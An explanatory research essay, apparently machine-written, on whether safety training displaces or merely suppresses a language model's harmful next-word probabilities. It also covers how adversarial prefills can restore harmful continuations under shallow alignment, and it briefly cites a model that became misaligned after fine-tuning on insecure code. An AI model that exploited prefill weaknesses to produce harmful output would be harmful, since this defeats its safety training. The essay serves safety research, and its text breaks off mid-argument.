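# Displacement and Suppression: How Safety Training Changes a Language Model's Word Probabilities Under Adversarial Framing

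## Word probabilities, safety training and the two accounts

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train it only to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and avoid harm, which produces an aligned model, the kind used in chatbots. Safety training is the part of this second stage aimed at avoiding harm. It makes harmful words less likely in ordinary use, but researchers are much less sure how it affects the other probabilities and whether harmful words stay less likely when someone writes a prompt to draw them out.

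Giordani (2025) gives a small example of this change in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which compares the fifteen most likely next words after "I wish I could" in the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The aligned version concentrated its probability on safe words such as "help" and "provide". The base version spread its probability more widely, and its list included "control" and "erase". So words like "control" were less likely after training than before. Where did the lost probability go, and would it come back in a text that made "control" the natural next word?

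### Tokens, logits and the softmax

Strictly, a model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set out the calculation in its usual form. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. A matrix turns that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then converts them into probabilities:

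p(token) = e^(logit of that token) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The division makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before that token.

An invented vocabulary has three words, "help", "fly" and "control", with logits of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. The exponentials are 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If training lowers the logit of "control" to −0.69 and changes no other logit, the exponential for "control" drops to 0.5 and the total to 8.5. The probability of "control" falls to about 0.06, and "help" and "fly" become more probable although their own logits have not changed. Training could also lower "control" to the same probability by raising the logit of "help" to 3.37 and leaving the other two unchanged.

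| | help | fly | control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After lowering "control" | 0.588 | 0.353 | 0.059 |
| After raising "help" | 0.853 | 0.088 | 0.059 |

When harmful words lose probability, other words have to gain it, so finding that harmless words gained probability adds little information. How the other words share the gain is more informative. In the second row, "help" and "fly" keep their old ratio of five to three, but in the third row the ratio of "help" to "fly" is much higher.

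A fall in the probability of harmful text is not very informative by itself either. Giordani also measured the probability that each version of Qwen gave to 400 ready-made answers from each of nine datasets, four harmless and five harmful. The aligned version gave lower probability than the base version to all nine sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with true answers, the average log-probability fell from −43 to −77. On a set of toxic answers it fell from −171 to −235, a proportionally smaller fall. Giordani reports no significant difference between the harmless and harmful sets. The likely reason is that the aligned version's probabilities are more concentrated everywhere, which leaves less for any text it would not have produced itself. A test of safety training therefore needs to compare harmful words with other words at the same point in the same text.

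### What the training methods train on

Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), according to the summary of current practice in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026).

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with model answers, and it raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a harmful request, the answer is normally a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that people who write example answers do not begin with a harmful passage and then break off to refuse, so the training data has no examples of refusing partway through a harmful answer.

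RLHF starts from human judgements about which of several answers is best. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores only answers that the language model generates. Qi and colleagues argue that once the language model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, training rarely penalises what it would have written after a different opening.

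DPO trains on prompts, each paired with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The gap can widen even while the preferred answer loses probability. Razin and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement, and it is distinct from the displacement account below.

All three methods work on whole answers. None of them specifically targets the word "control" after "I wish I could", so any change in its probability there is a by-product.

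### Prefill

A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of a chat model's answer for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives the example of a question about a favourite colour, with a reply already written as far as "it would be green because". The guide recommends the technique for skipping preambles, forcing output into a data format and keeping a character in role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling, and its Claude 4.6 models return an error when a developer tries it. Whoever runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, still controls the start of the answer.

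A prefill lets researchers put a base model and its aligned version at exactly the same point in the same text. It can also be an attack if the prefilled words already go along with a harmful request. An adversarial frame is a prompt or prefill that makes a harmful continuation the natural one, and the control is a neutral frame, which lacks this effect.

### The two accounts

On the displacement account, safety training moves probability from harmful words to benign ones. After "I wish I could", for example, "help" becomes more likely relative to both "control" and "fly". On the suppression account, training only lowers the probability of harmful words. The relative probabilities of the other words stay the same as in the base model, and the old preferences remain intact and can be brought out again by a suitable frame.

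The two names are used here for convenience, since researchers describe these positions in different terms. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, ask whether safeguards "truly mitigate dangerous capabilities or merely suppress them". Other work uses "suppression" more loosely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the word for how far the aligned model's log-probability for an unsafe token is below the unaligned model's, and in that sense displacement would also count as suppression.

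Much of the case for the suppression account comes from Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, which they call shallow alignment. They fed harmful answers to base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and used KL divergence to measure how much the two versions' probabilities differed at each token. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the aligned models' probabilities were largely the same as the base models'.

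Some people reach a similar view from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in the first stage of training, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that alignment captures the useful, assistant-like part of a base model's behaviour without extending it, and took this as further support. However, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis's key terms lack precise definitions, so supporters defend it with quite different kinds of arguments and critics attack their own readings of it. Even if alignment only selects among existing behaviours, that selection could be easy or hard to undo.

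The softmax never reduces a word's probability to zero, because the exponential of a logit is never zero. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, studies alignment that reshapes a base model's probabilities without reducing any to zero, combined with safety filters of limited computing power. In Dutt's experiments, extra filtering lowered the rate of harmful output, but the rate levelled off above zero. These results don't favour either account, because some harmful probability would also remain under the displacement account.

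However, there is also evidence that training affects much more than the harmful words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked for tokens that were more probable under a base Llama model than under an aligned one. Many were related to style and structure, and the paper concludes that alignment alters the distribution over the entire vocabulary "rather than only suppressing specific harmful words". But it also treats these tokens as places where training was incomplete, and it found more of them in harmful contexts than in benign ones, which gives some support to the suppression account. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the aligned model was Llama 3, so part of the difference between them may be unrelated to alignment.

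*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) draws its evidence from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In aligned models, the researchers could impair the weights behind harmful answers with little damage to useful ones. The two were more entangled in the base models. The researchers infer that alignment reorganised the weights, though they grant that its effect is hard to separate from that of further training in general. The finding is also compatible with the suppression account, even though reorganisation sounds like a deeper change than suppressing old preferences, because someone who holds that account would expect to find a compact mechanism for harmful answers.

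### Two questions in one

The choice between the accounts matters because a low rate of harmful output fits both. In the second and third rows of the table, "control" has the same probability, 0.059, so the two models would score the same on a safety test that counts harmful words. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models typically test only the safety-trained version before release. The score on such a test is a fair guide to the model's behavior under an unfamiliar frame if displacement is right and the new preferences carry over to new contexts, but it may be a poor guide if suppression is right.

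The accounts make different predictions under new framing only because each combines a claim about where the probability goes with a claim about persistence, meaning whether the change survives an adversarial frame. The first claim alone does not produce the difference. Suppose that an adversarial frame multiplies the exponential of "control" by sixteen. The exponentials become 5, 3 and 8 in the second row and 29, 3 and 32 in the third, so the probability of "control" rises to exactly one half in both. The two claims are also separable. Training might greatly strengthen "help" in ordinary conversation but have no effect after a hostile opening, or it might hold "control" down in every context while leaving the other words unchanged.

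Some recent work already measures persistence separately. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) trains models to misbehave, applies standard methods to remove the behaviour, and scores the initial removal separately from how far the behaviour returns after additional training. Additional training differs from a new prompt because it changes the model's weights. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* is more relevant to framing. Its staged training increased the average log-probability gap on unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer from 3.3 to 9.0, and the resulting models also resisted prefilled openings better. In natural logarithms, a gap of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a gap of 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely. How well a change persists evidently depends on the training method, and alignment need not be shallow.

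### Refusals, and words the model never learned

A contrast between harmful and benign words leaves out refusals, which probably gain the most probability from safety training at the start of an answer. When Qi and colleagues gave aligned models 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Halfway through a sentence such as "I wish I could", a refusal can hardly come next, so the probability has to go to other words. A researcher who counts refusal words as benign will find displacement at the start of almost every answer, which is a reason to count them separately.

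*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models decline some harmful requests, though less often than chat models do. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had. In LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT and so cannot contain its refusals, chat training seems to have added new mechanisms. Base models can also continue a refusal that has been started for them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the Llama-2-7B base model with various refusal openings, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%. Safety training could therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making those openings likely.

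Both accounts assume that the base model learned the harmful continuation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once learned, and they build safety in from the start, partly by filtering the training text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* applies this idea to dangerous knowledge. A model that has not learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be of much help with one, even if it never refuses. The research group trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. In a model like this, the harmful words would have a low probability before any safety training, so a comparison of the base and aligned versions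 might show almost no displacement or suppression.

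## How a paired comparison can tell the accounts apart

In a paired comparison, a researcher gives a base model and its aligned version the same text and compares their probabilities for the next word. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used an early form of this comparison, feeding an aligned model's partial answers to its base model. To test the two accounts this way, the researcher needs fixed lists of harmful and benign words. The harmful mass, h, is the total probability of the harmful words at one position, and the benign mass, b, is the total for the benign words. All other words together have probability r, so h + b + r = 1.

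### What each account predicts

Suppose a base model has h = 0.40, b = 0.10 and r = 0.50 at some point in a text. In a simple case of suppression, training divides the weight of every harmful word (the exponential of its logit) by 10. The weights of the three groups are now in the proportions 0.04, 0.10 and 0.50, which add up to 0.64. Dividing by 0.64 gives new probabilities of 0.0625, 0.156 and 0.781. The benign mass has risen by more than half, although training did not change the weights of the benign words, and the ratio b/r is still 0.2.

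In a simple case of displacement, the harmful mass falls to the same 0.0625, but the benign words gain all the probability that the harmful words lose. Then b is 0.4375, r is still 0.50, and b/r rises to 0.875.

| | h | b | r | b/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| After suppression | 0.0625 | 0.156 | 0.781 | 0.200 |
| After displacement | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.500 | 0.875 |

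A rise in benign mass alone therefore can't distinguish displacement from suppression, because it happens in both cases. Only a rise larger than suppression would produce is evidence of displacement. Under suppression, every word outside the harmful list grows by the same factor, (1 − h after training) / (1 − h before training). Here the factor is 0.9375/0.60, or 1.5625, so benign mass would be 0.156 under suppression. If the aligned model's benign mass is 0.4375, the extra 0.281 is due to displacement. Real models could easily fall between the two cases, and this calculation shows where they fall.

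An unchanged b/r is necessary for suppression but does not prove it, because training could make "help" more likely and "provide" less likely without changing b. A stricter test compares the ratios word by word.

Refusals can also distort b/r if the researcher leaves them in r. Suppose refusal words account for 0.02 of the base model's r of 0.50, and training moves all the lost harmful mass to them. The benign mass stays at 0.10 while r grows to 0.8375, so b/r falls from 0.20 to 0.12, as if training had made benign words less likely. If the researcher puts refusals in a separate group, the ratio of benign words to the remaining words is 0.10/0.48 both before and after training.

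Even a perfect measurement of these probabilities can't show what training did inside the model. Training could have cut the harmful weights tenfold, or it could have left them unchanged and raised every other weight tenfold. In the second case the weights would be 0.40, 1.00 and 5.00, which add up to 6.40 and give the same probabilities of 0.0625, 0.156 and 0.781. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so lowering the harmful logits by 2.30 has the same effect as raising all the others by 2.30. A claim of "suppression" based on outputs is therefore a claim about the ratios between words' probabilities. Finding out whether the model contains a component that holds harmful words down requires evidence from its internals.

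### Adding the adversarial frame

The ratio b/r shows where the lost probability went. Testing persistence requires a second frame, so the design is two-by-two, with the base and aligned models each continuing a neutral prefill and an adversarial one. The usual measure is the log-odds L = ln(h/b), which is positive when harmful words are more likely than benign ones. In a single frame, L is a poor way to tell displacement from suppression because training lowers it in both cases. In the table above, it falls from 1.39 to −0.92 after suppression and to −1.95 after displacement.

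Suppose the base model has (h, b) = (0.05, 0.20) after the neutral prefill and (0.40, 0.10) after the adversarial one. The aligned model has (0.005, 0.30) after the neutral prefill. If it has (0.36, 0.11) after the adversarial prefill, it is close to the base model, so the frame has undone most of the change. If it instead has (0.06, 0.44), the change has persisted.

| | L, neutral | L, adversarial | Shift | Shift minus base model's shift |
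|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.39 | +1.39 | +2.77 | |
| Aligned model, change undone | −4.09 | +1.19 | +5.28 | +2.51 |
| Aligned model, change persists | −4.09 | −1.99 | +2.10 | −0.67 |

The last column, the difference in differences, is the aligned model's shift under the adversarial frame minus the base model's shift. The subtraction is needed because an adversarial frame makes harmful words more likely in almost any model, with or without safety training. A large positive value, such as +2.51, means the frame closed most of the gap that training had opened. A value near zero means the gap stayed about the same, and a negative value means it widened.

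However, the difference in differences is misleading unless the researcher also reports the level of L under the adversarial frame. Suppose the aligned model whose change persisted had a harmful mass of 0.0005 after the neutral prefill instead of 0.005. L in that cell would be −6.40, and the difference in differences would go from −0.67 to +1.63. The model would look less robust only because it was safer after the neutral prefill, while its behaviour under the adversarial frame was the same. Conversely, if training had lowered L by just 0.5 in both frames, the difference in differences would be zero, which looks like perfect persistence, but harmful words would still be more than twice as likely as benign ones after the adversarial prefill.

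Calculating b/r in the adversarial cells connects the two questions. When the change is undone, b/r is 0.21, close to the base model's 0.20, so the balance among the other words has also roughly returned. When the change persists, b/r is 0.88, which points to displacement. But suppression could persist too, since an aligned model with h = 0.06 and the other words in their old proportions would have b = 0.157 and L = −0.96, far below the base model's +1.39.

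The return of harmful mass is weaker evidence without b/r. Giordani compared the probability of one harmful answer under three versions of Qwen: the base version, the aligned version, and one that had lost much of its alignment after further training on insecure code. The base and misaligned versions gave the answer similarly high probability. Giordani suggests that the misaligned version had reverted to its earlier tendencies, which may well be right, but training that taught harmful words afresh while keeping the aligned version's other preferences could produce the same harmful mass.

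The base model's shift is also a check on the frame. If L hardly rises in the base model, the prefill has not made a harmful continuation the natural one, so a low L in the aligned model is not evidence for or against persistence.

### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on text in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Base models normally continue plain text. A researcher who tests each model in its usual format therefore changes both the model and the format.

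Prompt format can greatly affect how often a model gives harmful answers. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small aligned models with and without their templates, leaving the weights unchanged, on a set of harmful requests called HarmBench. Removing the template raised the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma 2 2B. If the aligned model uses its template and the base model doesn't, some of the apparent effect of safety training may come from the template alone.

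The remedy is to test both models in both formats. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart did this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), using 120 pairs of base and aligned models on the unrelated task of predicting people's choices in bargaining and other games. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 9.7 comparisons for every one that the aligned model won. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the aligned model's template. The base model still led when the formats matched, but by less. The same check would be worth running for any claim about harmful words.

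No format is equally natural to both models. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled the chat template without trouble, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the study used a modified template for Gemma. A prefill creates a related problem because an aligned model may detect that it did not write the opening. A result that holds in both plain text and the template is more convincing than one from a single format, but it may be impossible to get for some pairs.

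### Words of several tokens

The definitions of h and b refer to words, but models assign probabilities to tokens, and a word may consist of several tokens. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, show that multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives the wrong result for many common models, including the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral. Their tokenisers, which split text into tokens, mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so after the token "harm" the model may start a new word or add "less".

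Suppose a tokeniser splits "harmless" into "harm" and "less". The token "harm" has probability 0.10, and the model follows it with "less" half the time. A researcher who counts only the first token adds the full 0.10 to the harmful mass, although half of it belongs to "harmless". Safety training could then raise the apparent harmful mass just by making "harmless" more likely.

Pimentel and Meister's correction takes the product of the word's token probabilities, multiplies it by the probability that the next token starts a new word, and divides by the probability that a new word starts at the word's own first position:

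p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(new word starts after it) / p(new word starts at its first token)

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the uncorrected probabilities of all possible words need not add up to one. Its example is the sentence opening "I was a mat", where the most likely next token is "ron", as in "matron". The simple calculation makes the probability of "mat" too high and that of the following word too low. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic studies with the correction. The measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same.

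Capital letters and spacing also matter, because "Control" and "control" are usually different tokens. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) chose a set of written forms for each answer, separately for each tokeniser, and added up their probabilities. No form in a set should be the beginning of another, or the sum will count some continuations twice.

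Some published scores for phrases are not probability masses. *Prefix Probing* (2025) scores refusal and agreement phrases by their average log-probability per token, to detect harmful prompts with little compute. A phrase of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 has the same average as a phrase of four tokens with probability 0.1 each, but the model would produce the two-token phrase a hundred times as often. These averages are useful for ranking prompts, but they can't meaningfully be added to h and b or used to calculate b/r.

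### Choosing the words

A researcher has to fix the list of harmful words before measuring any probabilities, and use the same list for both models. A researcher who instead picks the words after seeing which ones lost probability will find a fall in harmful mass whatever training did. For refusals, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used a fixed list of 22 openings, reviewed by hand, to track the probability of a refusal in five models. That probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 after it.

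The words that count towards harmful mass are harder to list because harm depends on context. "I wish I could control" might continue harmlessly with "my temper". Having reviewers read the whole opening works better than using a general list of bad words, but they will still disagree about some words. Repeating the analysis with a list made by other reviewers shows how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

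The two lists together should also cover a reasonable share of the probability. If h + b is 0.02 in one of the models, L describes the balance within only 2% of that model's next-word probability. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game whenever either model gave the scored words less than 80% of its probability on average. They needed this rule because the base models' probability on the scored words fell from about 90% to below 10% when they replaced a structured prompt ending with an unstructured one. An 80% threshold would be very hard to meet in open-ended text, where dozens of next words are reasonable, so a study of harmful continuations will probably have to accept lower coverage and report it for every cell.

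Nguyen's experiment avoids word lists by making the same word harmful in some prompts and harmless in others. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model must do, one harmless and one harmful, and breaks off just before the result. The experiment then compares the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails". Each of the 100 task pairs appears four times, so that each task comes first twice and is assigned to heads twice. Averaging the results cancels any general preference for "heads" or for whichever task comes first. However, the setting is rather artificial, and a preference over coin flips may not carry over to what a model writes after a hostile opening.

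These 400 prompts reuse ten harmless and ten harmful tasks, and Nguyen calculated the margins of error to account for that reuse. Treating the prompts as 400 independent observations would make the result look more certain than it is. Any study that builds many prefills from a few harmful topics would have the same problem if it treated them as independent.

### General sharpening

Alignment makes a model's probabilities more concentrated in general, an effect that *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured across several tasks. This effect can look like either displacement or suppression.

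The simplest form of sharpening is lowering the temperature, which raises every probability to the same power and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the words "help", "fly" and "control" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring them gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. "Control" has lost almost half its probability, and the ratio of "help" to "fly" has risen from 1.7 to 2.8. This matches the pattern of displacement, but the calculation is the same for harmful and harmless words, and "help" gained only because it was already the most likely word.

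Sharpening also distorts the two-by-two design. If each list contained a single word, squaring the base model's probabilities would double L in both frames, from −1.39 to −2.77 and from +1.39 to +2.77. The difference in differences would be +2.77, higher than the +2.51 in the example where the adversarial frame undid the effect of safety training, even though there was no safety training to undo here. Sharpening can still be recognized from the level of L under the adversarial frame, which is well above the base model's.

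*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that changing the temperature multiplies the log-odds of every pair of outcomes by the same factor and never changes which of the two is more likely. These facts help to distinguish temperature from other changes. If "control" was more likely than "fly" in the base model and is less likely in the aligned one, temperature cannot be the whole explanation.

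A sensible control is to find the temperature at which the base model best matches the aligned model on neutral text, apply it to the base model everywhere, and recalculate h, b and r from the full set of probabilities. Only the remaining difference counts as evidence about safety training. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) ran this kind of test on hyperfitting, a type of fine-tuning that leaves a model with very concentrated probabilities. It concluded that hyperfitting was not equivalent to lowering the temperature, because hyperfitting had reordered the tokens. Safety training seems likely to reorder some tokens too, because it turns answers into refusals, but a study still has to check this for the words on its lists.

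### Mismatched versions

The two models in a pair should differ only in the training under study. The Llama comparison in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* mixed versions 3.1 and 3, although the paper's appendix lists matched pairs for other experiments. This mismatch is easy to avoid when the developer has released a matched pair.

A matched pair can still be hard to interpret. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out that developers release many aligned models without disclosing the data and methods behind them. It found that the aligned version of Mistral 7B v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, so comparing that model with its base version would mostly measure the effect of learning to follow instructions. The researchers preferred to start from base models and do the safety training themselves, which lets them compare two models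 that differ only in their safety examples.

Another solution is to use a model whose developer has released a version from each stage of training. OLMo 3, for example, has separate versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When Nguyen ran the coin-flip test in plain text on OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference for the harmless task was near zero in the base version and after supervised fine-tuning, jumped after DPO, and then stayed the same. The preference never appeared in a sister model trained for reasoning, which went through the same kinds of training stages. The Instruct model's DPO data consisted of ranked chat responses, while the reasoning model's consisted of pairs of strong and weak reasoning. Comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown that the preference appeared after DPO, and a reader might have credited it to safety training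 in general.

### Base models that already refuse

The design uses the base model to represent the model before any safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* shows that this assumption can be quite wrong. The researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Each model wrote its single most likely continuation, and the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base versions refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%.

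They then looked for the cause inside the models, using an internal signal that differs between harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening this signal made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, but not in the LLaMA 1 base model, whose refusals were often short claims that it did not understand or could not help.

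The researchers warn against relying on the exact rates, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. A follow-up check in the discussion of the work supports this warning. It used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a well-documented public dataset. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format and all of them when the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of the latter refusals were claims of incompetence. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and a polite assistant in a text would probably decline a harmful request.

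Newer base models refuse at very different rates. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), three base models were given 200 harmful requests directly. Qwen refused 97.5% of them, Llama 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports rates between 15% and 48% for the base models it tested. The text that developers now use in the first stage of training is probably part of the reason. According to the models' technical reports, Qwen2's training text included instruction data and material written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Web pages collected after late 2022 may also contain refusals copied from ChatGPT.

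Choices about pretraining text can have large effects. Maini and colleagues tested base models before any instruction or safety training. A conventional model completed unsafe prompts harmfully 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model pretrained with safety in mind. A paired comparison would show little change for the safer model, or for EleutherAI's filtered models, however safe the aligned version was.

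The best control is probably to include at least one pair whose base model, such as Pythia, was trained on documented and largely unfiltered text. For any other pair, the researcher can report the base model's refusal mass in each cell and measure in the middle of a sentence, where either model is unlikely to refuse. Neither step restores the missing baseline. If an adversarial frame returned the aligned Qwen exactly to the preferences of a base model that refuses 97.5% of direct requests, the suppression account would be correct, but the model might still refuse most requests.

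## What the training objectives predict

The paired comparison measures how training changed a model's probabilities, but we can also predict the change from the quantity that training maximises. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the prediction is an exact formula, which gives suppression or displacement depending on how the reward model scores harmless answers.

### The best model under a KL penalty

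A reward alone would be a bad thing to train a language model on. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best model under such an objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood when this stage of training began:

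objective = average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

The number β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given change. To find the best model, write p for the model in training, p₀ for the reference and R for the reward of an answer. The objective is then the average of R − β ln(p/p₀) over answers that the model generates. Now define a new distribution:

p*(answer) = p₀(answer) × e^(R(answer)/β) / Z

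Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives R = β ln(p*/p₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*). Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p and p* are identical, so p* maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

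Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor e^(R/β) is the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. On this reading, training reweights the answers the reference model could already give.

Suppose a reference model's answers to a prompt have a 0.40 probability of being harmful, 0.10 of being benign, and 0.50 of being some other kind. These are the base model's numbers from the earlier example, applied to whole answers. If the reward is −2.30β for every harmful answer and zero for all others, the weight of the harmful answers falls tenfold and the other weights stay the same. Renormalizing gives probabilities of 0.0625, 0.156 and 0.781, which is pure suppression. If the reward is instead −1.86β for harmful answers, +1.48β for benign ones and zero for the rest, the probabilities become 0.0625, 0.4375 and 0.50, which is pure displacement.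 The same training method can therefore produce either result, with harmful answers equally rare in both.

Korbak and colleagues also describe a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise free to behave normally. Its target distribution gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and leaves all other texts at their original probabilities, apart from the rescaling. This is the limiting case of suppression, and it amounts to filtering the original model's output.

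An actual reward model is unlikely to behave like a filter, because it reflects human judgements and people prefer some harmless answers to others. Pure suppression would require every harmless answer to get the same score, whether careful or rambling. So the formula gives some reason to expect displacement, and when the request is harmful, much of the displaced probability probably goes to refusals. The formula alone doesn't determine how much, because that depends on the reward model.

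Neither kind of reward sets a probability to zero, because e^(R/β) is positive for any finite reward. But the factor can be very small. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores one point lower than another, training divides its probability relative to the other answer by about 22,000.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) note in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the reference model is often the version after supervised fine-tuning. The formula then describes only the change from that version. A comparison of the aligned model with its base model also includes the change from supervised fine-tuning, which may already have moved a lot of probability towards refusals.

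### From whole answers to single words

The formula is about whole answers, while the paired comparison looks at the next word. To get from one to the other, let V(text) be the average of e^(R/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might continue a text. The probability that the best model begins its answer with a certain opening is the reference model's probability for that opening, times V(opening), divided by Z. Dividing this quantity for an opening with one more token by the same quantity for the opening alone gives the rule for the next token:

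p*(token | text) = p₀(token | text) × V(text + token) / V(text)

Each token therefore gains or loses probability according to the rewards of the answers it tends to lead to. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives this kind of weighting in a more general setting, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the rule by the same division.

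Pure suppression of harmful answers can look like mild displacement of words in the test based on b/r, the ratio of benign mass to the mass of all other words. Suppose the reference model goes on to a harmful answer 2% of the time after the word "help" and 40% of the time after "get", neither of which is itself harmful. A reward that only penalises harmful answers, dividing their weight by 10, gives V = 0.982 after "help" and V = 0.64 after "get". The ratio of "help" to "get" rises by about half, although the reward treats all harmless answers alike. A small rise in b/r is therefore weak evidence of displacement, and the test works best for words that lead to harmful answers about equally often.

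Suppose that every answer with a particular harmful opening gets the same low reward, however it continues. Then V(text + token) equals V(text) for every token after the opening, the two cancel, and the rule gives the aligned model exactly the reference model's next-word probabilities. The penalty makes the opening very unlikely, but a prefill that supplies the opening bypasses the only place where the penalty has any effect. After the opening, harmful mass, benign mass and b/r are all the same as in the reference model. This is the strongest form of the suppression account, and it follows from the objective without any failure of training.

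However, the penalties cancel only if they are equal for both kinds of continuation. Suppose that after the harmful opening, the reference model continues harmfully 99% of the time and breaks off 1% of the time, and that the next token decides which. The penalty again applies to harmful answers, but now divides their weight by 100. If answers that break off get the same penalty because of how they began, the model still breaks off 1% of the time. If they get no penalty, V is 0.01 for continuing and 1 for breaking off. The weighted average is 0.0199, so the probability of breaking off rises to 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%.

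So the objective favours a lasting change whenever the reward model scores a recovered answer well above a fully harmful one. Whether reward models do this is an empirical question. Even with an ideal reward model, training might not get close to the optimum after harmful openings because, as Qi and colleagues noted, a model that has learned to refuse almost never generates such an opening.

### How an opening brings back rare answers

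Many openings are less decisive than this. They are common in harmful answers but also possible in harmless ones, and Bayes' rule then gives the share of harmful answers once the opening is in place:

odds after the opening = odds before × (probability of the opening in harmful answers / probability in other answers)

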